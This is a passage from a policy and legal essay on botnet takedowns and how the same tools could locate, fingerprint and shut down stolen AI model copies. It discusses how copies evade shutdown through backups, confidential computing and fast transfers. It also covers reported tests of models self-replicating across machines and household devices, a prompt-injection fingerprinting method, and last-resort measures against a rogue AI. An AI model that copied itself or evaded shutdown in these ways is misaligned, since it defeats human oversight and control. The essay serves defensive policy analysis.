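The author then rewrote the worm so that, from 1 April 2009, it would choose from 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 endings, most of them national ones such as India's .in. ICANN and the volunteers had less than three weeks to persuade the organisations that ran those endings to help. The vast majority did, but a few replied that registering addresses this way would break their national law, and some wanted a court order before they would block an address that somebody already owned.

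On 1 April the volunteers blocked every address on the list. But by then nearly a million computers had moved to the new version, partly because the volunteers had missed two addresses in March. Machines with the new version could also pass updates directly to one another, which blocking addresses could not prevent. A week later the author used these direct updates to install a fake anti-virus product and a program for sending spam.

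Most of the infected machines stayed infected. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 million and 13 million computers still carried its first two versions. Participants thought this was their biggest failure, and that their biggest success was keeping the worm's author from controlling those machines. But they were judging their own work, and the author may have held back for other reasons, such as the publicity.

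The group also took down a few legitimate websites by mistake but restored them promptly. The Rendon Group considers the error rate surprisingly low for such hasty work, though no regulator supervised the decisions. Some national registries later said they would stop blocking addresses for the newer version because of the cost or doubts about their legal position. Police from several countries followed the group's mailing lists but made no formal contribution.

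### Emotet and the German police

Police and prosecutors led the operation against the Emotet botnet in January 2021. Emotet spread through Word documents attached to emails. Its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, who stole data or installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of the botnet's several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

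Two EU agencies coordinated the operation. Europol helps police forces share information and plan joint action. Eurojust does similar work for prosecutors and judges, for example by helping them prepare warrants and requests for mutual legal assistance for the same day. Neither agency can order a company to switch off a server, so each country acted through its own institutions, which in France included the Judicial Court of Paris. This arrangement could also work for a stolen model if investigators knew where every copy was and every country with a copy took part.

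The authorities redirected infected computers to servers under their control and sent information about victims to national computer emergency response teams, which could warn the owners. They also used the seized servers to change the malware. *Good Europol Hunting* (2021), by the security company Arete, describes an update for every infected system that still contacted those servers. Arete credits the update to Europol, but Europol attributed it to Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA.

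The BKA said it had quarantined the Emotet malware on German victims' computers and changed its settings so that it could contact only a police server. The update that did this also contained a timer that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April 2021. Until then, the police wanted to secure evidence and let owners clean their systems thoroughly. The update also reached computers outside Germany, and American prosecutors said the authorities had intended infected computers in the United States and elsewhere to download it.

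Critics questioned whether the BKA had a legal basis for this even within Germany. It had acted as part of a criminal investigation, in which police may secure evidence. Redirecting the malware to a police server fits that purpose reasonably well, but uninstalling it mainly protects the victim from future harm. Such prevention is largely the job of the police forces of the sixteen federal states, and the BKA has powers to do it only in limited fields, such as international terrorism. German constitutional law also protects the integrity of people's computers against state interference, even when it is well meant.

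The BKA's best defence is probably the practical point that few computer owners would object to losing a program that steals their data. But this presumes the owners' consent, which someone who had paid for a copied AI model would not give.

### QakBot and the limits of an American warrant

QakBot spread through spam emails and gave ransomware groups a way into companies' networks. In 2023 the FBI got into its control servers and identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to be infected, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which instructed the infected computers to download a file that uninstalled QakBot. Industrial Cyber's *FBI, Justice Department launch multinational cyber takedown of Qakbot botnet* dates the start of the removal to 25 August. France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia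 also took part in the operation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

The uninstaller left any other malware in place and did not touch the owners' files. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the government had removed QakBot from tens of thousands of computers by the time it announced the operation on 29 August. This was far fewer than 700,000, but the removal had been running for only four days. Some of the other machines may have been switched off, or their owners may already have cleaned them.

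American judges can authorise this kind of removal under Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which took effect in December 2016. Before then, judges could generally approve searches only within their own district, one of 94 in the federal court system. The rule lets a judge approve remote searches of computers outside that district if someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location, or if an investigation into criminal damage to computers involves damaged machines in five or more districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners.

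The second situation was written with botnets in mind, and it saves investigators from applying for dozens of identical warrants. But the rule authorizes only searching computers and seizing or copying information. The Justice Department treats deleting malware as a way of seizing it, and judges have approved several warrants on that basis. Higher courts have had few chances to review this reading, because people whose computers the FBI has cleaned have little reason to complain.

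An American warrant has no force in another country. The Justice Department acknowledged this in 2013, but wrote that having a warrant would still support the reasonableness of a search if the computer turned out to be abroad. When a computer's location is concealed, investigators may learn which country it is in only after they have reached it. In 2015 the FBI used a single warrant from Virginia to identify visitors to a hidden website for child abuse images, and the search reached computers in more than 100 countries.

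The FBI knew that many of the computers infected with QakBot were abroad, and its servers instructed computers "in the United States and elsewhere" to download an uninstaller. Judges could authorise this for the computers in the United States. For those abroad, the United States needed either the consent of the governments concerned or an argument that international law did not require consent. The announcement of the operation names six partner countries but does not indicate whether other governments had agreed.

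The rule would cover only some thefts of AI models. If a thief runs a stolen model on a rented server, the second situation would not apply, because he has not damaged the server. The first situation might apply if he had hidden the server's location. The second would apply if the thief, or an AI agent copying itself, had broken into machines in five districts and installed the model there. If a rented server is at a known American address, investigators could get an ordinary warrant.

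### PlugX and asking first

French authorities asked other countries before removing a program called PlugX in 2024. PlugX lets an intruder control a computer remotely, and hackers linked to China have used it since at least 2008. One version copies itself onto USB drives and had spread around the world. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired the available network address of this version's control server for $7, according to The Hacker News (2024).

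Aimé and Meslay (2024), who ran Sekoia's sinkhole, report in *Unplugging PlugX* that more than 2.5 million network addresses in over 170 countries contacted it in its first six months. The number of infected machines was probably much smaller, because a machine's address can change. On a typical day, they counted 90,000 to 100,000 addresses.

The researchers found two ways to remove the worm. The first used PlugX's built-in command to delete itself, which the sinkhole could trigger by sending the same single reply to any infected computer. This left the worm on any infected USB drive. The second method could also clean a drive that was plugged in at the time, but it was more intrusive because it ran Sekoia's own program on the victim's computer and moved files around on the drive.

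Sekoia could have sent the delete command to every infected machine that contacted it. Because of the legal complications, it left the decision to national authorities, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection". It built a portal in a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Officials could use it to see the infected machines in their country and choose which networks or addresses to clean. The Paris prosecutor's office and the cyber unit of the French gendarmerie supervised the operation, and Europol passed the proposal to partner countries.

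After a public appeal, 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's records. Of these, 22 were interested in removing the worm and ten went ahead, mostly using the simpler method. The sinkhole sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses. In an updated report from December 2024, quoted by The Hacker News, Sekoia called the low number of addresses unsurprising because the countries that took part were not the most infected and some had selected only particular networks. About 15 countries accounted for over 80% of infections, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*. Most of the worm could therefore remain in place if a few governments did not take part.

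France began the removal on 18 July 2024, ten months after Sekoia acquired the address but only about three months after it published its findings and offered its help. The governments therefore accounted for the smaller part of the delay.

In the United States, the FBI first tested the delete commands to make sure they affected nothing else on a computer. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, for computers inside the country. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. According to a court filing cited in NTD's *FBI, DOJ Delete Chinese Malware From Thousands of US Computers*, more than 45,000 American addresses had been in contact with the malware since September 2023. The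 removal therefore probably missed many machines, even though the country had a clear procedure.

France avoided a dispute over sovereignty by asking other countries first, but it had to leave most of the infected computers alone. That was acceptable for a worm whose control server nobody was using. Asking first would be too slow for a stolen model, because the thief could move it before the countries answered.

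### Whether remote removal breaches sovereignty

Governments disagree about whether remotely accessing a computer in another state breaches that state's sovereignty. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026), a Japanese professor of international law who has represented his government in negotiations, sorts governments' positions into three groups.

France and the African Union take the strictest view, that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another country is a violation, even if it causes no harm. France's handling of PlugX was consistent with this view, but France had been less careful in 2019. That year, French gendarmes took over a server near Paris and used it to remove the Retadup worm from more than 850,000 computers, mostly in Latin America. No reports indicate that France asked the countries concerned for consent.

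Most Western governments accept that sovereignty limits cyber operations, but they would find a breach only if an operation caused physical damage or a loss of function, or interfered with the work of government. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by a group of international lawyers, takes the same approach. Removing malware could well be lawful on this view, because the computer works at least as well afterwards. Japan also takes this approach, and its new cyber defence law authorises officials to enter an attacker's server remotely and neutralise it.

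The United Kingdom doubts that sovereignty is yet a separate rule for cyber operations. It relies on the narrower ban on coercing another state in matters that state is free to decide for itself. The United States has said an operation abroad may break international law "in certain circumstances", without committing to a rule. Kurosaki thinks both countries want to keep their intelligence agencies free to enter foreign networks.

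China and Russia insist on sovereignty, although other governments accuse them of some of the largest intrusions. Kurosaki argues that this does not weaken the rule, because both states deny the intrusions instead of claiming a right to carry them out.

In remote removal, an infected computer in another country contacts the police server, and the server's reply changes software on that computer. A defender could also argue that nobody breaks into anything, since the server only replies. That is a fair description of the technique, but the computer's owner did not choose to make contact.

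The positions that Kurosaki compares are mostly about spies and soldiers. Police face a further objection because, unlike a spy who copies a file, an officer who deletes one under a warrant is enforcing the law. The 1927 ruling on exercising power in another state's territory therefore applies quite directly to the officer. The *Tallinn Manual* likewise requires consent, or some other specific basis in international law, before a state enforces its law in another country. A government that tolerates espionage could still object if the FBI carried out an American warrant on its territory by remote command.

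### Stolen weights under the same rules

Kurosaki is mainly concerned with the theft of AI models by foreign states. Copying a model's weights usually causes no damage or loss of function in the developer's systems, so most Western governments would have difficulty calling the theft a breach of sovereignty under their own approach. Under the strict view, the unauthorised access is itself the breach. Austria has already applied this view to industrial espionage.

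The table also includes the reverse case, in which police remotely stop a stolen copy on a server abroad without the other country's consent. The last column is an inference from the stated positions, because Kurosaki writes only about attacks on AI systems. It does not cover the separate limits on police enforcement.

| Position on sovereignty | Held by | Spies copy the weights | Police remotely stop the stolen copy |
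|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a breach | France, the African Union, Austria | Breach | Breach |
| Only certain effects are a breach | Japan and most Western states | Probably no breach | Probably a breach, if the server or program stops working |
| Not yet a separate rule for cyber operations | United Kingdom | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, unless it coerces the other state |
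| Breach possible "in certain circumstances" | United States | Unclear | Unclear |

Under the second row, a country could lose its most valuable model without being able to call the theft unlawful, and then break the law itself by disabling the stolen copy.

International law permits countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop breaching international law. Disabling a stolen copy might qualify if the other state's spies had taken it and the theft counted as a breach. It would not normally qualify against a private thief. Switzerland, for example, is not responsible for a theft merely because the thief rents a server in Zurich.

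A state could also plead necessity, but this requires a grave and imminent danger. A model disrupting hospitals might meet that test, but an unused copy on a disk probably would not.

Kurosaki believes that international law is moving towards the strict view, partly because governments now treat AI models as national security assets. The Biden administration, for example, created an export control on the weights of advanced models, though the government rescinded it in May 2025. Kurosaki argues persuasively that governments want to protect their own models, but it is less clear that they accept the matching limit on their own operations. The QakBot removal suggests that the United States does not.

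If he is right, governments that adopt the strict view could condemn the theft of a model, but they would give up most arguments for deleting the stolen copy without permission. They would then need a procedure like the one used for PlugX, but much faster.

### Botnets that came back

Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months after the takedown, when another botnet called TrickBot began installing it on computers. Microsoft detected new QakBot emails in December 2023, less than four months after the FBI's operation. American prosecutors charged QakBot's alleged leader, a Russian citizen, in May 2025. They said he and his partners kept attacking companies by other means after losing the botnet.

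One of the largest takedowns of 2025 took place the same month and targeted Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data. Microsoft had found about 394,000 infected Windows computers in two months. It obtained an American court order against some 2,300 web addresses that Lumma used, while the Justice Department seized the control panel criminals used to manage their thefts. Europol and a Japanese cybercrime centre helped suspend infrastructure in their regions. By July, Trend Micro reported that Lumma's activity was almost back to its earlier level.

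These networks came back because their operators were still free and still had the malware's code. The operators had to find new victims or new servers, which gave potential victims some relief and cost the criminals money. In QakBot's case, the authorities also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Someone who lost a rented server with a stolen model on it would recover more easily, because they would need a backup of the weights and another suitable server but would not have to infect any computers.

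### Infected computers and stolen models

Investigators could find machines infected with PlugX because they all contacted the same address. The malware needs a control server because its operator is somewhere else. The holder of a stolen model can run it on his own hardware without it contacting any other machine, so there may be no address for a sinkhole to take over. If he sold access over the internet, investigators could seize the address his customers used, much as Microsoft did with Storm-2139. They would learn about the customers and interrupt the business, but the weights would still be on his machine.

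The wishes of the person who controls the computer matter even more. The owner of an infected computer usually doesn't know about the malware and is glad to be rid of it, so the FBI can send its notices through internet providers after the removal. The operator of a stolen model wants to keep it running, and can disconnect the machine, ignore any command received and restore the model from a backup. An ordinary weight file also has no delete command like the one in PlugX. To disable the model remotely, police would have to break into the server against the operator's will, which is harder to do and harder to justify to the country where the server is.

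Botnet operations can also help even if they are incomplete. The Conficker volunteers left the worm on millions of computers but still prevented most of the harm, because the worm could do little without new instructions. Each computer that France cleaned of PlugX was one fewer for an intruder to use. But if police shut down nine of ten copies of a stolen model, the remaining copy is as capable as before, although the thief can do less work at once.

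Operators also adapt. Conficker's author responded to the volunteers within weeks by releasing a new version, and Perez warns that a capable AI system could itself work around attempts to interrupt it.

Malware is also easier to identify as illegitimate than a copy of an AI model. Nobody has a lawful reason to run Emotet on a stranger's computer, so police who found it there did not have to check for a licence, as they would if they found a model's weights.

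The comparison with malware removal works best when the stolen model is running on hijacked computers. A thief might break into a university's computing cluster and run the model there to avoid paying for hardware. The university would want the model gone and could give permission to remove it, so police would only have to tell the university which machines to check and would not have to act remotely.

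## Finding the copies and proving that they have stopped

A stolen model may not contact any server that investigators could take over, so they would have to look for it on the machines able to run it. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. The search would probably begin with the companies that run these centres and rent out the chips.

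### What a cloud provider can see

A provider knows the name and payment details a customer gave and the network addresses the customer logs in from. It also knows which chips the customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. It can measure how hard the processors work and how much data enters and leaves the machine, and it can see which addresses the machine exchanges data with.

These records can hint at what kind of work a customer is doing. Training a large model keeps many chips busy for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange data. During inference, the load usually rises and falls with the number of requests. A provider could often guess that a customer was running a language model but would struggle to tell which one, because a stolen model and a lawful open-weight model of similar size would look much alike.

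To tell an illegitimate copy from other models, someone would have to examine the file or the model's answers. Customers normally encrypt their traffic and can encrypt their disks with keys that only they hold, but a running program has to decrypt its data in memory. On a virtual machine, the cloud provider controls the software that divides the physical computer among customers, so it could technically read that memory, though providers generally promise not to. The provider has less access when a customer rents a whole physical computer, known as a bare-metal server.

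Confidential computing removes even that access by encrypting the memory with keys that stay inside the processor, so the company that owns the computer cannot read it. Hospitals can use this to protect patient records and AI developers can use it to protect their weights on rented machines, but a thief could also rent a machine with the same protection.

| Information | Ordinary virtual machine | With confidential computing |
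|---|---|---|
| Name and payment details given | Visible | Visible |
| Chips rented and hours of use | Visible | Visible |
| Processor load | Visible | Partly visible |
| Amount, timing and destination of traffic | Visible | Visible |
| Content of traffic and disks | Hidden if the customer encrypts it | Hidden if the customer encrypts it |
| Model in memory | Technically readable | Hidden |

Confidential computing could also help investigators. A chip with this feature can sign a statement listing the software it has loaded, so a regulator could in principle require customers to prove that they were running a permitted model. But every lawful customer would also have to declare its model, which would be a heavy demand for the sake of a few thefts.

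### Checking who the customer is

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal was based on a 2021 executive order about malicious cyber activity and parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) describes two main duties. Providers and their foreign resellers would have to run a customer identification programme, and providers would have to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in the training of certain large AI models.

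According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, providers would also have had to check foreign individuals who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer or exercised substantial control over it. The proposal covered bare-metal servers as well as virtual machines.

The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed it as not enacted in March 2025, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final version. President Trump revoked the AI order, one of the two orders behind the proposal, in January 2025. The other, from 2021, seems to remain in force, since a March 2026 presidential notice on govinfo continued the national emergency it relies on. It is unclear whether the department has formally withdrawn the proposal or left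 it unfinished.

Congress might bring in identity checks indirectly. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use of advanced chips, and a provider could hardly enforce limits on foreign users without knowing who its users were. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that it was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

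India already has a broader rule. Since 2022, its computer emergency response team has required data centres, cloud providers and sellers of virtual servers to record customers' verified names, contact details and reasons for renting. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

Such rules help most once investigators have found a suspicious machine and want to know who rented it. They do little to help find it. The American reporting duty covered training, but a thief already has a trained model and only needs to run it. The identity checks applied only to foreigners, so an American thief would have escaped them. A foreign thief could have used a front company or broken into someone else's account, as Storm-2139 did.

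### Fingerprints from the weights

Investigators can identify an exact copy by its checksum, a short number computed from the whole file that two different files will almost never share. But even slight further training changes the checksum completely, so investigators need a fingerprint to recognise a derivative. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) divides fingerprinting methods by the access they need. White-box methods examine a model's weights, while black-box methods send the model questions and study its answers.

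A language model's weights form large grids of numbers called matrices. Each matrix stretches the signals that pass through it by different amounts in different directions, and numbers called singular values measure those amounts. Rearranging a matrix's rows or columns leaves its singular values unchanged, and modest further training tends to change them only a little. Their pattern can therefore reveal that two models are related even when few of the individual weights still match.

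*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) fingerprints a model using the singular values and related eigenvalues of its attention weights, which determine how much each part of a text influences the others. The paper reports high accuracy after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), quantization (storing the weights less precisely) and pruning (removing some of them), with significantly fewer false positives than earlier methods.

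*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) builds fingerprints from the singular values of another group of matrices, which regulate how much of a signal passes through part of the network. In its experiments, fingerprints were very similar for related models and clearly different for unrelated ones. The method needs only the stored file, so a police laboratory could examine a seized disk without running a dangerous model.

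A derivative may also differ from its source in size and structure, which makes it difficult to compare their matrices directly. *FNF* (2026) instead compares which of the models' artificial neurons become active together when both models receive the same input. The laboratory would have to run the suspect model for this test, preferably on a computer with no network connection.

Weight fingerprints could ease one problem with the one-hour order. Irish officials had to check a match, but the developer did not want to send them its original weights. It could instead send a list of singular values, from which nobody could rebuild the model. The developer could deposit this list with a neutral body before any dispute arose, so that it could not later adjust the list to fit an innocent company's model.

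### Fingerprints from the answers

If a thief sells access to the model, investigators can send it prompts as any customer could. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) presents a method called LLMPrint, which exploits language models' tendency to follow instructions planted in their input. The researchers adjusted a set of prompts until a base model consistently preferred one word fragment to the other in chosen pairs. They then gave the same prompts to suspect models and checked whether the preferences matched.

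In tests on five base models and around 700 suspect models, LLMPrint identified a high proportion of the derivatives, with almost no false positives. It still worked after further training and quantization. It needs enough answers to measure a model's preferences, so a seller who limits the number of questions could make it less reliable. Future models may also be less susceptible to the planted instructions it relies on.

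In each of these experiments, the people who devised the method also ran the test. A court would want an independent laboratory to repeat the work, especially on the kind of model in dispute.

A match shows that two models are related, but not that either was copied illegitimately. Many companies lawfully build on the same open-weight model, so their models could match even if none of them had taken anything from the others. Investigators would still have to establish which model came first, who had access to it and what the licence allowed.

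### Searching a million workloads

Suppose providers scan a million customer workloads for a stolen model, and 20 of those workloads are running copies of it. A test that detects 95% of copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of other workloads would find about 19 of the copies, but it would also flag about 1,000 innocent workloads. Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct, so switching off every flagged machine would interrupt more than 50 innocent workloads for each copy stopped.

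The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.002% for even half of the alarms to be correct. An experiment with a few hundred models cannot establish a rate that low. If a test raised no false alarms on 700 unrelated models, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.4%, which would mean about 4,000 false alarms in a scan of this size.

A second, independent test with the same accuracy would reduce the flagged workloads to about 18 copies and one innocent machine. But investigators would have to look inside about 1,000 innocent machines to run it, and a judge might well refuse a warrant for a machine with a 2% chance of holding stolen weights.

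Fingerprints are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching everyone's machines, so it would be much better to start from a lead, such as the address an attack came from or a record of where the stolen file went. If leads narrowed the search to 1,000 workloads that included all 20 copies, the original test would find about 19 of them and raise only one false alarm.

### Stopping all of them at once

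Even if investigators found all 20 copies, they might not stop them all. If each shutdown order had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all 20 worked would be about 36% (0.95^20). On average, one copy would survive, and the thief could make more from it. For a 95% chance of stopping every copy, each order would need about a 99.7% chance of success.

Real orders would not be independent. If one cooperative provider hosted all 20 machines, a single decision could stop them together, and the chance of stopping them all would be close to 95%. With 20 small hosts in ten countries, the first successful order would warn the thief, which might make the remaining orders more likely to fail.

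The thief would not need much warning. A one-terabyte model is eight trillion bits, so a link that carries ten billion bits a second can move it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Real transfers are somewhat slower, but if a German host switched off its machine at 9:00 and an American host followed at 9:30, the thief would still have time to copy the American file twice. The EU's one-hour deadline would be too long if hosts acted at different times within the hour.

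Authorities would therefore have to agree on a time and keep the orders secret until then. Each host could first block the machine's outgoing connections, which takes seconds, and then deal with the machine. That would prevent a last-minute transfer, but the thief could still use a backup made earlier.

The number of copies might also grow during the operation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model copied itself across machines on three continents during a test by Palisade Research. If an agent could do this outside a test, a list of 20 machines might be out of date before anyone served the orders.

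### Copies on personal hardware

A data centre host keeps records and can usually switch off a rented machine remotely. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres or to monitoring and restricting what runs in them, but they place monitoring consumer computers in their lowest class of readiness. Their ratings cover only the technology, not whether a government would let foreign inspectors in.

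Someone who runs a copy on their own hardware has no hosting company, so police would have to find the building, get a warrant and search it. A few chips in an office use far less electricity than a data centre and attract less attention, and if the holder uses the model offline, there is no network traffic to trace. Sales records might lead police to the chips, but Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have none.

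He suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering them towards the cloud, which would keep most copies where a host could switch them off. But universities and small companies would then depend on the large cloud providers, a dependence that European governments are trying to reduce.

Smaller models can run on much less powerful machines. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* describes experiments, published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, on whether models could spread between household devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed many of the steps but had trouble completing all of them. Stronger models completed the whole sequence in tests that left out some security measures. According to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*, the researchers also ran a model across 15 cheap Android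 TV boxes, but said that they did not yet have a full "rogue replicator".

Anthropic roughly estimated that small models might be able to spread by themselves by the end of 2026. It warned that they would be hard to shut down because they would have no central switch-off point. As with a botnet, though, most owners of infected devices would presumably want the model removed. Anthropic recommends watching for unusual network traffic and isolating infected machines.

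### Measures of last resort

Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of the US government. His paper for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, covers only measures that might work worldwide and that one country might take alone at short notice, which rules out most precise measures. Each of the three he examines would do great damage or might not work.

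One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably. A data centre's computers might survive while the surrounding region lost its electricity, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

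Governments could also try to shut down the internet by disrupting the system that routes traffic, or the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the directory's root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses without the directory. Disconnecting the physical network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would then have to remove it without the internet, while banks, emergency services and industrial plants struggled to operate.

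Vermeer also considers releasing other AI programs against a rogue AI system. Some, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Others would hunt for its copies and delete them. No such tools exist, and they could get out of control. They would also enter computers in other countries without permission, which France would call a breach of sovereignty.

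He concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance. Where they can identify specific targets, he thinks less destructive options, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be better. An ordinary theft would not come close to justifying these measures, and they might not even solve it, because the thief could keep a backup on a disconnected drive and reload it later.

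### Proving that a copy has stopped

It is fairly easy to prove that one known machine has stopped. Barnett suggests that rival states could, as a last resort, switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let each other's inspectors check that the chips had no power. Proving that no copy survives anywhere is much harder, because someone would have to rule out every disk that might hold one.

The simplest evidence is a statement from whoever holds the copy. American orders to delete models, such as the one against Everalbum, rely heavily on such statements. A cloud provider could sign one that names the machine, the time it stopped and the employee responsible. A court could reasonably give this some weight, because the provider has a business to protect and could face penalties for lying. A thief's claim that he has deleted his backups is very weak evidence.

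An outside auditor could confirm that the machine is off, look for backups and other machines rented by the same customer, and run fingerprint tests on any suspicious files. But auditors can only examine places they know about. OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint for six days in July 2026 even though it controlled its own systems, and a thief would be trying to hide the copies.

Network logs can show how much data left a machine before the auditor arrived. Encryption hides the content of a transfer but not its size. If a machine holding a one-terabyte model sent out only 20 gigabytes during the thief's entire rental, the complete file almost certainly did not leave over the network. If it sent out two terabytes, the file may have left, and investigators can follow the destination address in the logs. This works only if the provider kept the logs. They also cover only that machine, and the thief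 had the file somewhere else before he uploaded it.

Barnett argues that even tamper-proof logs from the first day of training would not prove that no copy had escaped, because someone might still read the weights from the hardware's physical signals. The developer would find this easier than any outsider. So an authority could honestly report that 20 named machines had stopped and that the logs showed no large transfer out of, say, 18 of them, but not that the model was gone. It would have to keep watching for some time, for example by using output fingerprints to check new services that seemed to offer the same model.

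### Keeping the evidence

Wiping the disk removes a copy, but it also destroys evidence and cannot be undone if the order was a mistake. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights, but somebody else could then steal them and run the model.

The order of the steps can reduce the conflict between stopping the model and preserving evidence. On an ordinary virtual machine, the provider can cut the network connection, pause the machine, save its memory and disk, and then shut it down. The model stops at the pause, and the evidence survives. If the customer used confidential computing, the saved memory may be unreadable, and a shutdown may destroy the keys to it. Investigators might then have to choose between stopping the model immediately and leaving it running while they try to obtain the keys. Cutting the network connection first would at least prevent the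 model from doing harm elsewhere in the meantime.

An international operation that seized twenty machines in ten countries could leave ten police forces each storing a stolen model as evidence, in addition to any copies made for courts and defence experts. The governments could agree on one custodian, encrypt the file and divide the key between two institutions so that neither could open it alone. But a country might refuse to hand over a disk that it regarded as evidence for its own prosecution.

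There is less reason to keep an exact copy. If its checksum matches that of the developer's original, a court can order the developer to preserve the original and let the police wipe the seized weights once they have saved the logs and other files. An expert could still examine the same model later, and a customer who turns out to have a valid licence could get a new copy. A seized derivative may be the only copy anybody admits to having, so the court should keep it until the time for an appeal has passed.
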